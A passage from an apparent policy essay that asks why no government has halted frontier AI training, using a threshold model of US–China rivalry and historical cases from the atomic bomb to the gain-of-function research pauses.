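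The model can include that doubt. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that China would secretly continue. The feared loss of 30 becomes 30q, and a halt beats security measures once the probability that the warning is true passes (8 + 30q)/50. An official who gives the warning a 50% chance of being right would then favour a halt if q is below about 57%. If cheating also meant that a halt would prevent only 60% of the damage instead of 90%, q would have to be below about 38%. The official therefore doesn't need to trust China, and inspections that lowered the chance of undetected cheating from 60% to 30% would change the decision in either version.

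AI training sites are large and few, which would make them easier to inspect. No such inspections exist, but there is some groundwork. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay, describes twelve rounds of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, and a 2024 meeting in Beijing where scientists from both countries agreed on red lines for AI, such as copying itself. The essay also concedes that this work rarely reaches policymakers.

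The military agreement is weak evidence that Washington would accept a shared limit on training. It probably constrains neither army much, since commanders have their own reasons to keep control of major operations, and nobody can check whether either side complies. In the same interview Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The talks still contradict the broadest version of the race argument, that any limit helps the rival.

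### Why nobody ordered a halt

| Government | Frontier developer at home | Strongest measure in force | Power over the leading American laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mistral AI, behind the leaders | Binding duties, with power to order a withdrawal | Sales in Europe |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, owned by an American company | Voluntary testing | DeepMind's work in Britain |
| Australia | None | Inquiry | Data centres in Australia |
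| China | Several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Security assessment before public release | None |
| United States | Most of the leaders | Power to restrict exports, used for 18 days in June | The most of any government, though no statute plainly covers training |

No government in the table has halted training, and the 20 that signed the September statement didn't ask for a halt. Race framing therefore can't fully explain Washington's refusal. Party politics can't fully explain it either, since leaders of the left and the right signed the same modest text.

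But most of these governments could not have halted the main laboratories, so their failure to do so proves very little. Their requests are more informative, because asking requires no legal power. Their countries had no lead in AI to lose, so leaders who thought the warnings had a substantial chance of being true could have asked for a pause without giving up much. Perhaps they found the warnings less convincing than their statement implied. They may also have chosen requests that 20 governments could agree on and that Washington might one day accept. The leaders also wrote that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and a poorer country could see a halt as a way of keeping it behind.

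Dependence on American technology probably matters too. After the June cut-off and the order to stop sharing models with Britain's institute, a European or British minister who might demand a halt has to consider what else Washington could withhold. Evidence from inside the United States can't show this pressure, because American officials don't depend on other countries for their models. If the pressure is strong, other governments' restraint partly reflects American policy, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how they would judge the warnings alone.

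The ideal test of rivalry's influence would be a government that has its own frontier laboratories, the legal power to stop them and no rival to fear, but no such government exists. China has the laboratories and the legal power, but it sees the United States as a rival. Britain comes closest to having no rival to fear, but a law that stopped Google DeepMind from training models in London might move the work to California.

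## What happened when scientists warned during earlier technology races

American governments have heard warnings like these before. Officials had an enemy in mind when they made decisions about the atomic bomb in 1945, the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and biological weapons in 1969. Rivalry mattered much less to decisions about genetic engineering in the 1970s and dangerous viruses in 2014. Work stopped in three of these five cases, including biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War.

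### The atomic bomb

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. One recalled a "neck-and-neck race with the Germans", according to the US Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. He later wrote that security officers had suspected him of spying and that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Almost everyone else stayed, but as Germany neared defeat, small groups in the project's Chicago laboratory began to question using the weapon.

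On 11 June 1945, seven scientists sent the US government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which urged it to demonstrate the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island before dropping it on Japan. They thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

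The 1945 Franck Report also included an argument for officials who cared only about the race. The argument was that if international control was hopeless, America should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, because rivals would start later and the American lead would grow. The proposal was closer to a release restriction than to a halt in bomb production.

James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes how Army censors inked out some sentences, even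 in the archive copies.

Compton was also one of four senior scientists, with Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, whom the government had asked for advice. In the Nuclear Museum's view, officials set up this panel partly to appease discontented scientists. The panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that scientists disagreed about the bomb's use, but that its own members saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wanted to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb beforehand, and said they had no special competence in politics. The Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group that advised the president, agreed on 21 June, according to a history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office.

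James Byrnes, President Harry Truman's representative on the committee that advised him about the atomic bomb, later explained that a demonstration bomb might have failed and that Japan might have moved American prisoners to the site. Officials' main recorded reason for using the bomb was to end the war quickly. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled Byrnes also saying that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage in Europe. Historians still disagree about how much that influenced the decision.

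In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America during the war, and that America's lead obliged it to show restraint. According to the Nuclear Museum, Byrnes had already refused to pass on an earlier memorandum, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*.

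Groves was meanwhile looking for evidence against Szilard and wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser for help, as Gene Dannen documents in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible, but his evidence is the lists themselves.

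Truman never received the petition and may never have heard the Franck Report's argument. The events of 1945 are therefore better evidence that a few officials can stop a warning before it reaches the president than of how a president weighs a warning against competition with a rival. AI company insiders today can at least make their warnings public by posting on X.

### The hydrogen bomb

In the autumn of 1949 the warning did reach the president. After the Soviet atomic test, some scientists and senators wanted a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. None of the eight members present would endorse the crash programme, although they thought it had a better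 than even chance of producing a weapon within five years.

Six members argued that America should never build the Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because designers could make it as large as they liked. They thought America could retaliate against a Soviet attack about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with the Super. Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed instead that America invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that the pledge could work without inspectors, since instruments would probably detect a test.

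The committee wanted to compete with the Soviet Union without building one weapon. In the same report, it urged the Commission to give high priority to studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The five commissioners then split three to two against the Super. Lilienthal (1949), the chairman, set out both sides in a memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He believed the weapon would add nothing to America's strength and would undermine its work for peace. Henry Smyth, another opponent, pointed out that waiting was easier to reverse than going ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean objected that renouncing the bomb would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly", but even he wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control before proceeding.

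Lewis Strauss, who sided with Dean, told the president in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that it was unwise to unilaterally give up a weapon an enemy could be expected to have. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and said this and other military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection. They added that American restraint would not stop others from building the bomb. In the threshold model, these two effects, a large feared loss and a rival who carries on, put a halt out of reach. A pledge not to build the bomb would have removed both if Moscow had kept it, but Truman did not propose one.

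On 31 January 1950, Truman said in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor (Truman, 1950). He had told the Atomic Energy Commission to "continue its work" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter of the same day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, he directed it to find out whether the weapon was feasible. But in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. By then Britain had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos.

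R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recalled that at the final meeting Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb and, hearing that they could, said America had no choice. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman had also complained of being "blitzed into the thing by the military establishment". Both remarks could be accurate. Truman would have needed little persuading if he thought he had no choice, but the generals and senators had helped to frame the question he asked.

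Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee had been basically right. He wrote that advocates had treated forgoing the weapon almost as surrender, when America could have waited safely. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But York's argument requires only that America could have caught up in time, even if Stalin had pressed ahead. In 1952 America had already tested an atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

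### What happened to Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the Commission, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his communist associations before and during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in spring 1954, Fermi defended the advice he and Oppenheimer had given, saying that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). A three-member board voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, with Smyth dissenting, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

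The government's case against Oppenheimer involved more than his warning. He had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence, and the majority of the commissioners said they gave no weight to his opinions on the hydrogen bomb. But the board had called his conduct in that debate disturbing, and the charges showed other advisers that someone might later examine their advice as evidence of disloyalty. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

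### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, during the Cold War, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. His decision shows that rivalry does not always rule out restraint.

The warnings came from people with ties to the government. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had visited the army's germ laboratory at Fort Detrick in 1963 as a consultant to the arms control agency. An officer told him that germs were attractive because they cost much less than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best reason to avoid them, since America would be showing poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. He spent years arguing this to officials, including Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become Nixon's national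 security adviser. Nixon's science advisers, chaired by Lee DuBridge, also recommended ending the offensive programme. DuBridge was one of the six who had advised Truman never to build the hydrogen bomb.

Historians offer several explanations for why DuBridge's side won this time. Jonathan Tucker gives weight to most of them in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002).

The simplest explanation for Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons in 1969 is that he gave up very little. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and America had thousands of nuclear weapons for retaliation. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." In 1949, Truman's advisers had similarly argued that the country didn't need the hydrogen bomb because it could retaliate with atomic bombs, but Truman rejected the argument.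 It was more convincing in 1969 because America by then had hydrogen bombs.

But the military still saw some use in germ weapons. Large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could work over wide areas, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive research in case of a Soviet surprise. This makes Meselson's argument about cost more important. The United States could afford expensive weapons, so renouncing a cheap one protected its lead and served its interests in the rivalry.

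Domestic politics helped too. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and a leak on Okinawa the next year injured American personnel. Nixon wanted to answer critics of the Vietnam War while keeping tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using there. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the policy review, so the Joint Chiefs no longer spoke for the whole Pentagon, as they had in 1949.

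These explanations are compatible, and one case isn't enough to rank them. Tucker's combination of causes is more convincing than any single cause, because critics had made the moral argument for years before anybody in power acted on it.

The Soviet Union did not follow the United States in giving up biological weapons. It signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme, as Boris Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. An official today could cite the programme as proof that rivals cheat, but the cheating did America little known harm because the American deterrent had never depended on biological weapons.

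### Two pauses without a race

In July 1974 eleven American biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, or DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for drug resistance, toxins or tumour viruses might escape. Nobody had been hurt, and some of the signatories would have to delay their own research. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

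The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of it with graded precautions, stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Those rules did not cover private companies, and Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none.

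The historian Susan Wright's account of the Asilomar conference, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), is less admiring than most. She argues that the organisers reduced a broad question to laboratory safety, leaving out uses such as weapons, and so kept control in scientists' hands. Soviet biologists attended at about the time their government was starting to apply the new methods to germ weapons, but the American scientists didn't see their work as a race against a rival.

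The 2014 pause concerned gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous. In 2011 two teams made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In July 2014 a group of scientists led by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for curtailing such experiments until someone had properly assessed the risks. Many in the group studied disease but didn't do these experiments, so they were less like insiders than Berg was. Some virologists replied that the research helped the world prepare for natural pandemics.

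In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories exposed staff to live anthrax, sent out a flu sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu strain, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the White House cited these accidents when it stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. NIH exempted some projects, and the government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review system.

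In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order restoring a pause on federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The order also cut off funding for such work in China. Many Republicans believed that the Covid pandemic had begun in a Chinese laboratory with American funding, so rivalry with China and party politics both favoured a pause. Trump refuses to slow AI, but he evidently does not object to stopping research in principle.

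### What separates the cases

| Case | Rival in view | Military value, as those in charge saw it | Who could stop the work | Accidents or harm by then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Japan, then the Soviet Union | High | The president | None | Use without warning |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Soviet Union | High | The president | None | Full development |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union | Low | The president | Nerve gas accidents | Renunciation |
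| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None that scientists had in mind | Not considered | The scientists, then NIH | None | Pause of seven months, then rules |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | None | Low | Federal funders | Accidents with other research | Pause of three years, then review |

Perceived military value fits the results better than rivalry does, but this explanation is partly circular. Germ weapons look worthless in the table because Nixon decided they were, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs, and the hydrogen bomb looks valuable because Truman rejected advisers who said it added little. Predicting a decision would require knowing beforehand whose estimate of a weapon's value the president would accept. In 1969 the defense secretary wanted the review, and in 1949 Defense Secretary Louis Johnson backed the bomb.

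Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 without evidence that they had caused harm. When accidents did lead to restrictions, they involved related work rather than the research that was restricted. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, a year after nerve gas killed thousands of sheep in Utah. In 2014, the White House paused funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Accidents seem to make officials doubt the people in charge, including their ability to manage other work safely.

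Scientists were able to pause recombinant DNA research in 1974 largely because they were a small community that could stop its own work. That explanation fits few other cases. The Chicago scientists could not have stopped the atomic bomb, because the army had the material and the design. The frontier AI companies are more like the DNA researchers in that they are few and know each other well, but they compete for investors as well as scientific credit. Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 pause, wrote in 2008 that the scientists who raised the alarm had mostly worked in public institutions and could speak freely, and that this would be harder because so many now worked for companies.

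The three pauses were also narrow. Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones, and biologists went on with most of their research. A halt to AI training would be narrow too, but officials would be giving up the part of the technology they value most. In that respect frontier AI looks more like the hydrogen bomb than like biological weapons. It resembles biological weapons in the risk of losing control. Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and a weapon that may harm its owner is worth less in a race. Officials who came to believe that frontier models carried this risk would have less to fear from a rival getting them first.

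### How much weight five cases can bear

If rivalry had no effect and chance alone decided which three of the five cases ended in a pause, both cases without a rival would still end in one 30% of the time. So the pattern would prove very little even if the sample were random, which it isn't. These cases are famous because the scientists were eminent or the outcome was dramatic, and warnings that officials quietly accepted or ignored have left fewer histories. Adding one more case can change the impression. From late 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons, after years of scientists' warnings about fallout. This pause between rivals ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

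The larger difference is who owns the technology. Truman and Nixon could stop a weapon by declining to build it, and NIH could stop an experiment by withholding a grant. No company had shareholders or customers with a stake in the decision. The American government pays for very little frontier AI training, so an equivalent decision today would mean forbidding private work, probably through a new law. Trump faced the same limit with his 2025 order. He could suspend federal grants at once, but for privately funded experiments he only asked officials for a strategy, with proposals for legislation if their existing powers fell short.
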